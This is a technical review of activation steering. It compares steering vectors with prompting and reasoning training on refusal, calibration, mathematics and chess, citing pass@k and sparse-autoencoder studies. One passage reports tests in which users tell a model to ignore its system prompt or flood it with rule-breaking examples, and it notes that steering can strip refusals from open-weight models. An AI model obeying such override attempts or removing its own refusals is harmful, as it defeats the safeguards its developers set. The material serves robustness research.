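Whether a model refuses a request depends mostly on the first few words of its response. After "I can't help with that", it will most likely give a reason or an apology, and after "Sure, here's how", it will most likely answer. A steering vector only has to influence this initial choice, because the model then tends to continue what it has started. The steering direction also doesn't have to change partway through, since a model that has started refusing should normally keep refusing.

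Suppose the vector adds 3 to the log-odds of a refusal, log(p / (1 − p)), for every request, where p is the chance that the reply opens with a refusal. The model would then refuse a harmful request 83 per cent of the time instead of 20 per cent, and a harmless request 17 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent. If 100 in every 10,000 requests are harmful, it would refuse 63 more harmful requests and about 1,570 more harmless ones.

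Conditional steering can avoid most of this. While the model reads the request, the program measures how far the model's state lies along a second direction, which separates harmful requests from harmless ones. It adds the refusal vector only if the measurement passes a threshold. Suppose this check catches 95 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless ones. The model then refuses 80 of the 100 harmful requests, nearly as many as before, but only about 30 more harmless ones than without steering. Most of the difficulty is now in designing the check, which is an ordinary classification problem, rather than the vector. Even after their negative results, Kurzeja and his colleague remained hopeful about using conditional steering to fix specific bad behaviours.

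Checking each request before steering also protects general ability, because the program then leaves most inputs unsteered. Without the check, it steers the model on every request, including mathematics problems. Earlier studies had found that steering for other behaviors can change how often attacks succeed and how often the model refuses by mistake, so Yang and colleagues included both among their side effects. A developer who steers a model to sound warmer should therefore test its refusals again. People can also use steering to weaken refusals deliberately, which is a particular risk for models whose weights are public.

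The case for steering over prompting is also strongest for refusal, because the user may try to talk the model out of refusing. Wu and colleagues tested a similar situation in their follow-up to AxBench. They used vectors to stop Gemma models from producing certain kinds of content and compared them with system prompts that forbade it. Without attacks, the prompts worked better, scoring 1.258 out of 2 on the 27-billion-parameter model, against 1.031 for the vector.

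They then tried 20 simple rules while the user told the model to ignore its system prompt. With the rules at the start of the prompt, prompting scored 0.275 on the 27-billion-parameter model, and the vector scored 0.734. Prompting did worse on the larger Gemma-3 model than on the smaller one, probably because the larger model is better at following instructions, including the attacker's. The vector isn't part of the text, so the user can't simply tell the model to ignore it.

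A second kind of attack filled the prompt with examples of the model breaking the rules. The vector again beat a system prompt placed at the start, but it only matched one placed after the user's message, and developers can easily move the prompt there.

Neither test included a model trained to resist the attacks. Developers normally train models to refuse, and a user can't tell a model to ignore its weights any more than a steering vector. The experiments show that a vector can be harder for a user to override than a prompt, but not whether it could replace the training that taught the model to refuse.

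### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence, about 70 per cent should be correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error. To calculate it, sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

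ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

Here n_g is the number of answers in group g and N is the total.

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 easy questions and 40 of 100 hard ones correctly, and reports 90 per cent confidence in every answer. Because the confidence is always the same, all 200 answers fall into one group with an accuracy of 60 per cent, and the calibration error is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. If a steering vector lowers the reported confidence to 60 per cent for every answer, the calibration error falls to zero.

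Users have gained very little, because the model still states the same confidence whether its answer is likely to be right or wrong. They can't use that confidence to decide which answers to check. Two other measures show this. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The ranking score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer came with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

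| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every question | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 60% on every question | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% on easy, 40% on hard | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

The models in the last two rows both have a calibration error of zero, but only the last model's confidence separates easy questions from hard ones. The middle model's score also depends on the mix of questions. If the next 200 questions are all hard, its accuracy will be 40 per cent while its confidence stays at 60 per cent, an error of 0.20. The last model's error would still be zero.

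A fixed vector is well suited to lowering confidence across the board, because it changes the tone of every answer in the same way. Separating easy questions from hard ones requires some signal about each question. The vector can't supply that signal, but the model may already have it and express it too weakly. Suppose the model had claimed 95 per cent on the easy questions and 85 on the hard ones, which again gives an error of 0.30. A vector that took 1.75 off the log-odds of every claim would lower these to about 77 and 50 per cent. The error would fall to about 0.06, and the gap between easy and hard would widen from 10 points to 27. But the answers would stay in the same order, so the ranking score wouldn't change. If the model had been slightly surer about the hard questions than the easy ones, the same vector would have made that mistake more obvious.

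The comparisons above cover calibration much less than style. AxBench doesn't score it, and Yang and colleagues don't include it in their 15 measures. Stolfo and colleagues mention that earlier researchers had steered uncertainty. That work lowered AI agents' overall certainty so that they would explore more. To show that steering had done more than this, a study would have to report a ranking score as well as the calibration error. It would also have to compare the steered model with one whose confidence had been lowered by a fixed amount, which takes one line of code and no access to the model's activations.

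### Why these behaviours suit a vector

Where steering did well, the model could already produce the behaviour. The most successful style vectors were learned from replies the same model had written when prompted for that style. The behaviour also varied by degree, like the length of a film plot or the confidence of a claim. This was true even of refusal, since the vector changes how likely a reply is to refuse. Finally, the target stayed the same throughout the reply. Heyman and Vandeputte found that prompts affect some tokens more strongly than others, but a flattering reply is meant to be flattering throughout.

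The failures fit the same pattern, because in each one the right output depended on details of the request that the vector didn't contain. A vector couldn't produce a different closing sentence for every request, or the number of sections someone had asked for. Lowering confidence uniformly couldn't separate easy questions from hard ones.

Every step in mathematics has this difficulty, as in the earlier example of solving 3x + 5 = 20. Steering might still help if the model can already work out those details and only needs to do so more often. Steering would then rely on an ability the model had before any reasoning training.

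## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or brings out existing ones

Steering amplifies abilities the base model already has and can't add new ones, so whether it can replace reasoning training depends partly on whether that training adds any. Training might raise the base model's success rate on some kind of problem from one attempt in fifty to nine in ten, or it might teach the model to solve problems it always failed before. An ordinary test score can't distinguish these cases because it comes from a single attempt at each problem.

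### Counting what a model can solve in many attempts

Researchers usually tell these two possibilities apart with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. In a hypothetical test with two problems, the base model might solve the first 30 per cent of the time and the second 2 per cent. After training, it might solve the first 90 per cent of the time and never solve the second.

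| Attempts at each problem (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 64 | 86% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

With one attempt, the trained model scores almost three times as high as the base model, but with enough attempts, the base model solves both problems while the trained model still solves only one.

To reduce the role of chance, researchers draw n answers, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and average over every group of k they could have picked:

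pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If one of four answers is right and k is 2, three of the six possible pairs don't include it, so pass@2 is 0.5.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for mathematics, code and visual problems in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama. The trained versions were mostly rewarded only for correct answers, not for format. They did better than the base models on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128.

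They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves and tested it along the way, on 821 competition problems and on MATH500, an easier set:

| Stage | Competition, 1 attempt | Competition, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
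| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

By the end of training, the model could no longer solve about 43 of the competition problems that the base model could solve in 256 attempts. But most of the gain in single-attempt accuracy came in the first 150 steps, when the model had lost hardly any of those problems. Six training algorithms all finished their main runs within about two points of the base model's 69.1 per cent. There is therefore stronger evidence that this training failed to widen the range of solvable problems than that it always narrows it.

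A model can also get the right answer by luck. Answers in AIME, a US school competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues used that many attempts on AIME, so they removed the easily guessed problems and read the models' reasoning on the hardest ones left. The base model had answered seven of these. Five had at least one sound solution, and a sixth was unclear. The trained model had answered six, four of them soundly. The sample is small, but the same pattern appeared in coding problems, where a lucky guess will almost never pass a full set of tests.

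This is encouraging for steering. The trained model scored 28.3 per cent with one attempt, while the base model scored 69.1 per cent with 256, so training had captured only part of what the base model could already do. In principle, a vector that made the base model's correct solutions more common could outperform the training. But pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k attempts matches the answer key, and steering would have to make correct solutions more likely without the key.

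### Longer training and help from a teacher

Reinforcement learning might stay within the base model's range partly because GRPO gets no training signal from a problem when every attempt fails. At a 2 per cent success rate, the chance of at least one success is 15 per cent with eight attempts and 48 per cent with 32. When Yue and colleagues raised the number of attempts per problem in training from 8 to 32, pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large k.

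Longer training might get around this. As a model improves on easier problems, it may start to occasionally solve harder ones, and then it can learn from those too. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites ProRL (Liu and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that prolonged training can extend what a model can solve.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025), a separate report from NVIDIA, describes one such long run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and about 136,000 tasks. The NVIDIA team kept the usual penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, but periodically replaced that copy with a more recent one so that the model could keep changing. Single-attempt scores rose by 14.7 per cent in mathematics, 13.9 per cent in coding and 54.8 per cent on logic puzzles. The large gain on puzzles might reflect a new ability, but the score would also jump if the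 model had mainly learned what each type of puzzle required. The starting model had also already been distilled from a teacher model, so its new skills may have built on what it learned from that teacher.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses pass@k to find problems at or beyond the edge of what a model can solve, deliberately brings in a teacher to guide the model on those, and then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what the model learned. This raised pass@256 above the base model's in the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. The result is consistent with Yue and colleagues' finding that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, widened the range of problems a model could solve. In both cases the new material came from outside the model, so a method that only amplifies existing abilities couldn't have supplied it.

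### What reinforcement learning did to chess moves

This process is hard to observe in mathematics because a model can phrase the same step in many ways. In chess, each position has a short list of legal moves, and puzzles have a known best move. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore built small chess models from scratch. They pretrained the models on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then applied reinforcement learning, rewarding them only when every move in a puzzle was correct.

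Single-attempt scores rose throughout. The smallest model's 16-attempt score also rose, but the larger models' 16-attempt scores stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly. For the larger models, more pretraining was often a better way to raise the 16-attempt score than more reinforcement learning.

The researchers then checked whether reinforcement learning had simply made the model more decisive. If so, each move's new probability would be its old one raised to some power α above 1, rescaled so that the total is still 1:

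p_new(move) ∝ p_old(move)^α

With α = 2, the probabilities of three moves change from 60, 30 and 10 per cent to 78, 20 and 2 per cent. The most likely move becomes more likely, and the order of the moves never changes. In a 50-million-parameter model, a closely related test of this rule accounted for only a little over half of the variation in the trained model's preferences.

On easy puzzles, training mainly raised the probability of a correct move that the model already rated as likely. On hard puzzles, training more often brought a correct move from below 5 per cent probability into the model's top three, but it also more often reinforced a wrong move that the model already ranked first. In one hard position, the pretrained model assigned about 95 per cent probability to a wrong move. Over 750 steps of reinforcement learning, the correct move rose from near-zero probability to become the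 most likely, while another wrong move kept a substantial share of the probability.

Shen and colleagues describe moves like this as "nearly absent" beforehand. But a move with a 4 per cent chance turns up at least once in 64 samples 93 per cent of the time, so many of these discoveries would still count as abilities of the earlier model under pass@64. This partly reconciles the two camps, since they can describe the same change as surfacing a rare move or as reweighting an existing one.

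The difference matters more for steering than for pass@k. A vector that only made the model more decisive would help when the right move had a 60 per cent probability. But if the right move had 30 per cent and a wrong one had 60, the vector would cut the right move's probability to 20 per cent. To match reinforcement learning on hard puzzles, steering has to raise the right move above the one the model rates most probable, and the right move differs between positions.

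Shen and colleagues also found that a chess model's performance after reinforcement learning depended heavily on how well it had learned to predict moves during pretraining. They saw a similar link in a one-billion-parameter language model trained mostly on mathematical text. If steering also relies on abilities learned during pretraining, it should work much better on a well-pretrained model than on a weak one.

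### Steering set directly against reinforcement learning

Du and colleagues compared steering with reinforcement learning more directly, using Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They trained a single sparse autoencoder on activations from the starting model and from checkpoints throughout its reinforcement learning, so that each feature meant the same thing at every stage. Only about ten features changed substantially. Those that grew mostly marked arithmetic symbols, the edges of formulas, and breaks between steps, while those that shrank included features for the people, objects and units in the problem.

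They then added the directions of the strengthened features to the starting model. They scored answers strictly, requiring the right answer inside a set wrapper, and leniently, ignoring the wrapper:

| Model | Strict accuracy | Answers in the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.0% | 9.2% |
| Steered | 19.2% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 53.3% |

According to the abstract, steering recovered around 80 per cent of the gain from reinforcement learning, but on these figures it recovered all of it. Random directions didn't have this effect. The lenient score changed only modestly, so most of the gain came from the model putting answers where the marking program would find them, when it could already work those answers out. The same problem inflated some of the recovery figures given earlier.

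When Du and colleagues continued the training for another 2,000 steps, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent. This real improvement in problem solving came more slowly than the change in format. The steered model matched only the short run, so that result doesn't show that adding these directions could reproduce the later improvement.

Another of their tests supports the view that this ability was already present. They took 29 grade-school problems that a mathematics model, always choosing the most probable token, got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. With random sampling, the earlier model solved an average of 23.5 per cent of these problems in a single attempt and all 29 within 64 attempts. But a success rate that high suggests that most of these problems were not very hard for the earlier model, so the result is weak evidence about harder ones.

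The most discouraging result for fixed steering involved a small set of arithmetic features. Removing them lowered mathematical accuracy substantially, while removing comparable formatting features or random ones made almost no difference. Yet adding the arithmetic features to the base model recovered only a small part of the gain from reinforcement learning. Du and colleagues think reasoning depends on a computation the model has to sustain as it works, which fixed steering can't supply. A vector trained for the purpose might still do better than a sum of features chosen by hand.

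### Vectors that start a chain of thought

An earlier test of computed vectors was apparently more successful. Zhang and Viteri (2024), in *Uncovering Latent Chain of Thought Vectors in Large Language Models*, added an instruction to each of about 300 questions, either to think step by step or to answer immediately. They computed a difference-in-means vector from the two sets of activations. They then added this vector to the model in place of the instruction to think step by step, either once while the model read the question or at every token of its answer.

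| Model and method | GSM8K | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, written instruction | 73.9% | 69.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, vector added once | 79.2% | 71.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, vector at every token | 78.3% | 71.5% |
| Mistral 7B, written instruction | 50.7% | 50.1% |
| Mistral 7B, vector added once | 51.4% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B, vector at every token | 48.2% | 51.4% |

The vector therefore outscored the instruction by less than 2 points on average. Zhang and Viteri searched for the best layer and strength for each vector, and a similar search over wordings might have raised the instruction's score by as much.

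The bigger problem is that they compared steering only with the instruction, not with the same model given neither. Both models were instruction-tuned, and such models often write out their working without being asked. In one of their examples, four schools each send a boys' and a girls' basketball team, with five players and a coach in each team. The unsteered Mistral model already set out its working in numbered steps, but it counted only one team per school and answered 24. The steered model counted both and answered 48. The steered answer was better, but the example doesn't show that the vector caused the model to start reasoning.

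These results mean that a computed vector can have roughly the same effect as the prompt "think step by step". Developers already had that prompt and still trained reasoning models, so a vector that only matches its effect is unlikely to replace training.

The online replication with small Llama 3.2 models used MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with up to ten options per question, so guessing would score a bit over 10 per cent. The steered model and a reasoning model both scored about 23 per cent. The author attributed a gain of only 3 per cent to ordinary post-training, and reported steering results from the layer that worked best. With differences this small, picking the best of many layers could account for much of the apparent benefit of steering.

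### A backtracking signal that the base model doesn't use

Pass@k is calculated from a model's answers. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, the backtracking study introduced earlier, Jake Ward, Chuqiao Lin and colleagues looked inside models for an ability that reasoning training might have drawn on. They compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with Llama-3.1-8B, the base model it came from.

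The researchers ran both models over the distilled model's solutions and computed a backtracking vector from each. They got the best results from activations at layer 10, about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually near the start of the previous sentence. The word "Wait" hadn't appeared by then, so the vector could capture something that leads up to backtracking.

The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, and for random vectors with this many dimensions it is almost always very close to 0. So before any reasoning training, the base model already had much the same direction as the distilled model.

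They then added each vector to each model and measured how often words such as "wait" and "hmm" appeared:

| Source of the vector | Added to the base model | Added to the distilled model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | No backtracking | More backtracking |
| Distilled model | No backtracking | More backtracking |

The effect of steering depended on which model received the vector, and hardly at all on which model it came from. The base model's vector made the distilled model backtrack about as well as the distilled model's own vector did, but neither vector had this effect on the base model.

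The control experiments make it unlikely that an arbitrary change to the activations would have the same effect. Vectors for deduction and for setting up a problem had much less effect on the distilled model, as did adding the average activation or making the existing activations larger. Random noise produced some extra "Waits", which the researchers couldn't explain. The vector also doesn't work by directly raising the probability of "wait", because vectors from later layers raise it more but are worse at causing backtracking.

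A model can represent something without acting on it. Suppose one number in the residual stream rises when a line of reasoning looks shaky, and a later layer multiplies it by a weight to set how strongly the model favours backtracking. The weight is 0 in the base model and 3 in the distilled model. Adding 2 to the number therefore adds 6 to the push toward backtracking in the distilled model and nothing in the base model, no matter how accurately the number tracks shaky reasoning. Training has changed the weight, which adding to the number can't do.

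It makes sense for a base model to have such a signal. It learned to predict text written by all sorts of people, and noticing when a writer seems to be going wrong helps it predict what comes next. The model needs a separate skill to use that signal to correct its own work.

The direction is active in much ordinary text, sometimes without any backtracking, and the model sometimes backtracks when the direction is inactive. The researchers think it may be one of several signals that work together. Their measure could also miss a base model that corrected itself using different words, such as "actually, no". They studied only one pair of models, in which the reasoning came from distillation, so the experiment doesn't show how reinforcement learning produces backtracking.

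This result is mixed evidence for steering. A developer can compute a useful vector from a model without reasoning training, but in this case the vector worked only in a model with that training. A different vector might work in the base model, and the trained vectors of Venhoff and colleagues do get base models to carry out reasoning steps. But finding a representation in a base model isn't enough to show that steering along it will produce the behaviour.

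### When "latent ability" becomes too loose to test

People on both sides of this debate talk about latent abilities, but they don't always mean the same thing. If a latent ability means that the model would produce a correct answer given enough samples, the number of samples, k, has to be limited. Yue and colleagues point out that with an astronomically large k, even picking tokens at random would produce a correct solution. Without a limit, every model would count as already having every ability, and no experiment could show that training had added one.

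Repeated failure doesn't prove that a base model can never solve a problem. If 1,024 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A model that fails a problem in 256 attempts may solve it in 10,000, so a claim that training added a new ability means little without the number of attempts.

The backtracking study found a matching representation in the base model, but adding that direction never made the base model backtrack. This is evidence of a latent ability if a matching representation is enough to count as one. A critic could just as reasonably call it evidence of a missing ability, because the two readings agree on the experimental result and differ only on what counts as an ability.

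Whether steering can make a latent ability reliable depends on how far it has to raise the success rate. Suppose a steering vector multiplies the odds of a sound solution by 20 on every problem. The success rate would rise from 50 to 95 per cent on one problem, from 2 to 29 per cent on another, and from 0.1 to only 2 per cent on a third. All three abilities could be called latent in the base model, but steering would make only the first reliable.

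This also makes the amplifier view testable. Researchers could sample the base model 1,000 times on each of a set of new problems, check the working, and group the problems by success rate before steering the model. If vectors only amplify existing abilities, the gains should come mostly from problems the base model already solves occasionally. If a steered model regularly solved problems on which all 1,000 attempts had failed, the vector would be doing more than amplifying an existing ability.

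## How much of reasoning training a fixed vector can hold

A direct test of the amplifier view is to run the same reinforcement learning twice, once on all of a model's weights and once on a single vector per layer. If the scores match, whatever the training added fits into those vectors. Sinii and colleagues ran this test on seven models, and the two scores were similar in six. Matching scores don't show what the vectors do, though. In one model, the opening word of the answer accounts for more than a third of the gain.

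### One vector per layer against full training

Each run trained on about 40,000 math problems from DeepScaleR, a public collection. At every step, the model made several attempts at each of 128 problems and received a reward for each correct boxed answer. The vectors started at zero, so the steered model was initially identical to the base model.

Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers and a residual stream of 3,584 numbers, so its vectors contain 28 × 3,584 = 100,352 numbers in total. The model has 7.6 billion weights, or about 76,000 for each number in the vectors. These are the average scores on six mathematics tests:

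| Model | Before training | Vectors | Full training | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.3% | 23.2% | 22.7% | 102% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2% | 36.4% | 37.1% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.1% | 42.3% | 41.3% | 107% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 18.1% | 33.9% | 33.6% | 102% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 24.8% | 43.3% | 43.5% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.7% | 26.1% | 26.1% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.9% | 9.1% | 11.5% | 68% |

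The exception is Llama-3.1-8B, which reached only a low score with full training too. Meta's instruction-tuned version scored 21.7 per cent before any of this training, nearly twice what the base model reached after reinforcement learning. Replacing a reinforcement learning run like this one is therefore a much smaller task than replacing everything a developer does after pretraining.

Qwen2.5-7B scored 45.9 per cent on MATH500 before training, 74.7 with vectors and 77.3 after the researchers' own full training. Other groups reported 78 to 82 per cent for full reinforcement learning on this model, and 88.1 for a distilled model of the same size. Test settings differ between groups, so these figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that the vectors matched a moderate amount of training but fell short of the best available.

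On the hardest tests, full training sometimes produced almost no gain for the vectors to match. Qwen2.5-7B scored 13.3 per cent on the 2024 AIME before training, 12.8 with vectors and 13.6 after full training. But the 14-billion-parameter model improved on the 2025 AIME, from 3.3 per cent to 15.4 with vectors and 12.1 with full training.

Training so few numbers saves some memory and time. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the optimiser's memory shrank from 13.8 gigabytes to 240 kilobytes. The time spent copying updated parameters to the program that generates the attempts fell from 52 minutes to 34 seconds per pass through the data. But training still required generating and marking all the attempts, and even the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model took about nine hours to train on 16 H100 graphics processors.

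### Format and randomness

Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored near zero on these tests, as it did on GSM8K, most likely because it rarely put its answers in the required box. It had to learn this format first with both the vectors and full training, so their matching scores partly reflect better formatting.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct should be a cleaner test because Meta had already trained it to follow instructions. When Sinii and colleagues trained it on GSM8K in a separate experiment, vectors and full training both raised its GSM8K score from 66.0 to 87.2 per cent. On MATH, a set of competition problems, training on similar problems raised its score from 32.5 per cent to 50.8 per cent with vectors and 52.4 per cent with full training.

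The MATH result is less impressive than it looks. The starting score of 32.5 appears to come from sampling, where the program picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. When the program always picked the most probable token instead, the model scored 52.3 per cent on 500 MATH problems before reasoning training, as much as full training had achieved. Sampling creates many chances for error over a solution of several hundred tokens, and training probably helped largely by making the model's most probable tokens even more probable.

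The comparison across seven models avoids this problem. The untrained models always used the most probable token while the trained ones sampled, which if anything favours the untrained models. In this comparison, training improved Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by only 4.4 points, and the vectors reproduced the whole gain.

### One layer at a time

With a vector at every layer, it is hard to tell which of them matter. In their follow-up study, Sinii and colleagues therefore trained one vector at one layer, leaving everything else alone, and repeated this for every layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These are the average scores for the Qwen model on the same six tests, counting layers from 0 to 27:

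| Version | Sampled tokens | Most probable tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.3% | 24.8% |
| Untrained, answer begins with "To" | about 25% | about 35% |
| Vector at the last layer | 29.4% | 38.7% |
| Vector at the best single layer | 40.1% (layer 16) | 43.9% (layer 15) |
| Vectors at all layers | 42.9% | 42.6% |
| Full training | 43.8% | 46.0% |

One vector of 3,584 numbers, added near the middle of the network, recovers 87 per cent of the gap between the untrained and fully trained models with sampling and 90 per cent without it. Choosing the best of 28 layers by test score inflates these figures slightly, but several neighbouring layers did almost as well. With sampling, the Llama model scored 24.7 per cent using the best single vector, compared with 11.7 per cent untrained and 26.4 per cent after full training.

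Under sampling, no single vector matched the full set in either model. Several matched it when the model always output its most probable token. The researchers suggest that a single vector shifts the model's token probabilities in the right direction but doesn't concentrate them enough. That would fit the Llama results, where always choosing the most probable token raised the untrained model's score from 11.7 to 21.5 per cent, two thirds of the way to the score that full training reached under sampling.

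Layers 23 and 24 of the Qwen model scored about 21 per cent, far below their neighbours. The researchers traced this to the normalisation step at the start of layer 25, which rescales the state before the layer uses it. A vector placed just after that step worked almost as well as one at layer 25. A poor result from one layer therefore doesn't mean that steering has failed for that model.

### The first word

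The last-layer vector is the easiest to understand because no later layer processes it. Adding it to the final state raises or lowers each possible next token's score by a fixed amount (ignoring one last normalisation). In the Qwen model, the vector pointed most strongly toward the token "To", as in "To solve this, we first...".

The bonus is the same at every position, but its effect depends on how likely the token already was. Suppose it adds 3 to the score of "To", which multiplies the token's odds by about 20. At the start of an answer, where the model might give "To" a 30 per cent chance, the probability rises to 90 per cent. Halfway through an equation, where the chance might be 0.01 per cent, it rises only to 0.2 per cent. A constant vector can therefore change the opening of an answer and leave most of the rest nearly as it was.

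Sinii and colleagues measured these changes on 1,000 training problems and confirmed that the largest were for "To" as the first token. They then removed the vector and put "To" at the start of the untrained model's answers. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points with either way of choosing tokens, about three quarters of the last-layer vector's gain.

With sampling, that one word closes more than a third of the gap between the untrained model and full training. If the program also always picks the most probable token, the untrained model reaches about 35 per cent, roughly two thirds of the way from its sampled score to the best score from full training. Neither change involves training. The accuracy figures don't show whether the opening improved the working or only produced more answers in the expected form.

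For the Llama model, the word was "Step" and the effect was weaker. With sampling, the last-layer vector closed only about a fifth of the gap. When the program picked the most probable token, starting the answer with "Step" worked better than the vector, probably because the vector stays active after the first word and disrupts later ones. The same two openings ranked highest when the researchers trained on a different set of problems, so they aren't specific to one dataset.

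### What the other layers do

The first word can't explain the whole improvement, because vectors at middle layers gain about 10 points more than the last-layer vector. The researchers next studied a vector at the second-last layer, which only one more layer processes. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, lets each token take in information from earlier tokens. The second, a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each token separately.

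In the Qwen model, the second-last-layer vector kept more than half its gain when it skipped the final layer's attention but passed through its MLP. When it skipped the whole final layer, it had about the same effect as the last-layer vector. A new vector trained at a point between the final layer's attention and MLP scored 38.8 per cent, slightly above the second-last-layer vector's 36.9. In the Llama model, training at this point also gave nearly the same score as the second-last-layer vector, 19.9 against 20.1 per cent, although the routing tests were less clear.

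So at this depth, steering mostly changes what the model computes from information it has already gathered, and has little effect on which earlier tokens it attends to. In the Qwen model's text, steering made "calculations" more likely where the model had favoured "solution". It also made line breaks and Python comment markers more likely. The researchers think such changes may stop the model from ending too early and lead it to write a block of working.

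Middle-layer vectors are the most effective, but nobody has explained them nearly as well. In the first study, Sinii and colleagues compared each vector with the directions that represent words in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The vector at layer 2 was closest to programming terms and people's names. The nearest words included "correctness" and "necessity" at layer 17, and "because" and "therefore" at layer 30. They suggest that the model uses its middle layers to check its steps, but a list of similar words is weak evidence for this. A language model grouped the words, and the vector at layer 17 passes through many more layers before it affects the text.

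### Moving vectors between models

If a vector only strengthened something that every related model shared, it should work in all of them. The follow-up study swapped full sets of vectors between models with the same number and width of layers. Here 100 per cent means that the borrowed vectors gained as much as vectors trained for that model, and a negative figure means that they lowered its score:

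| Vectors from → used in | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base → instruction-tuned | 94% | 55% | 74% |
| Instruction-tuned → base | 38% | 36% | 28% |
| Base → mathematics version | 36% | 32% | n/a |
| Mathematics version → base | 32% | 74% | n/a |
| Instruction-tuned → mathematics version | 21% | 5% | n/a |
| Mathematics version → instruction-tuned | 31% | −34% | n/a |

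Vectors moved from a base model to its instruction-tuned version kept more than half their effect in all three families, and consistently more than vectors moved the other way. One plausible reason is that instruction tuning had already taught the model some of what the base model's vectors contain, so vectors trained afterwards leave it out. For a developer, the minus 34 per cent result matters as much as the 94 per cent one. It could not have been predicted from the two models' shapes, so vectors made for one version of a model need testing again on the next.

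Cai and colleagues trained separate vectors for physics, chemistry, materials science and biology on the same base model. They found that the more closely two subjects' vectors aligned, the more training on one subject helped with the other. Alignment accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in transfer, but that figure comes from only six pairs of subjects and could easily change.

### What a constant cannot express

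Two inputs are enough to show why a fixed vector v can't always match (δW)h, the effect of a weight change on the state h. Take the weight change

δW = diag(1, −1),

which adds the first number of the state to the first output and subtracts the second number from the second output. For h = (1, 0) the output changes by (1, 0), and for h = (0, 1) it changes by (0, −1). No single v equals both. The best compromise in squared error is (0.5, −0.5), which captures half of the change.

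How much a constant loses depends on the inputs as well as on the weight change. Suppose the same δW acts on (10, 1) and (10, −1). The output now changes by (10, −1) and (10, 1), and v = (10, 0) captures 99 per cent of that in squared terms. In general, if μ is the average state, the best constant is (δW)μ, and the share it captures is

|(δW)μ|² / average of |(δW)h|².

A fixed steering vector therefore works well when the weight change acts mostly on what the hidden states have in common. This may not be rare, because the hidden states of many models share a large, nearly constant direction.

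Attention has a separate limit. When the model processes token i, it gives every earlier token j a score for how relevant it is, then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. Leaving out a scaling factor, the score is

score(i, j) = hᵢᵀ M hⱼ,

where M combines two of the layer's weight matrices, one that forms a query from token i and one that forms a key from token j. If steering adds v to every token's state, the score becomes

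hᵢᵀMhⱼ + hᵢᵀMv + vᵀMhⱼ + vᵀMv.

The second and fourth terms don't depend on j, so they shift the scores of all the earlier tokens equally and don't affect the shares. That leaves the original score and vᵀMhⱼ, which changes token j's score by the same amount whichever token is attending to it.

If a solution sets x = 5 on one line and y = 2 on another, the model should attend to the first line when it needs x and the second when it needs y. If its attention is initially split equally between them, a fixed vector can add 2 to the score of the x line, which then gets 88 per cent of the attention even when the model needs y. Retraining can change M by δM, which adds hᵢᵀ(δM)hⱼ to the score. This term depends on both tokens, so it can match each variable to its own line.

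The formula ignores two details that let the vector do slightly more. Normalisation divides each state by its size, so the same v affects a small state more than a large one. Most current models also encode position by rotating queries and keys, which makes hᵢᵀMv depend on the distance between the two tokens. A vector could then make some tokens attend further back than others, but it still couldn't match a token to the content of a particular earlier line.

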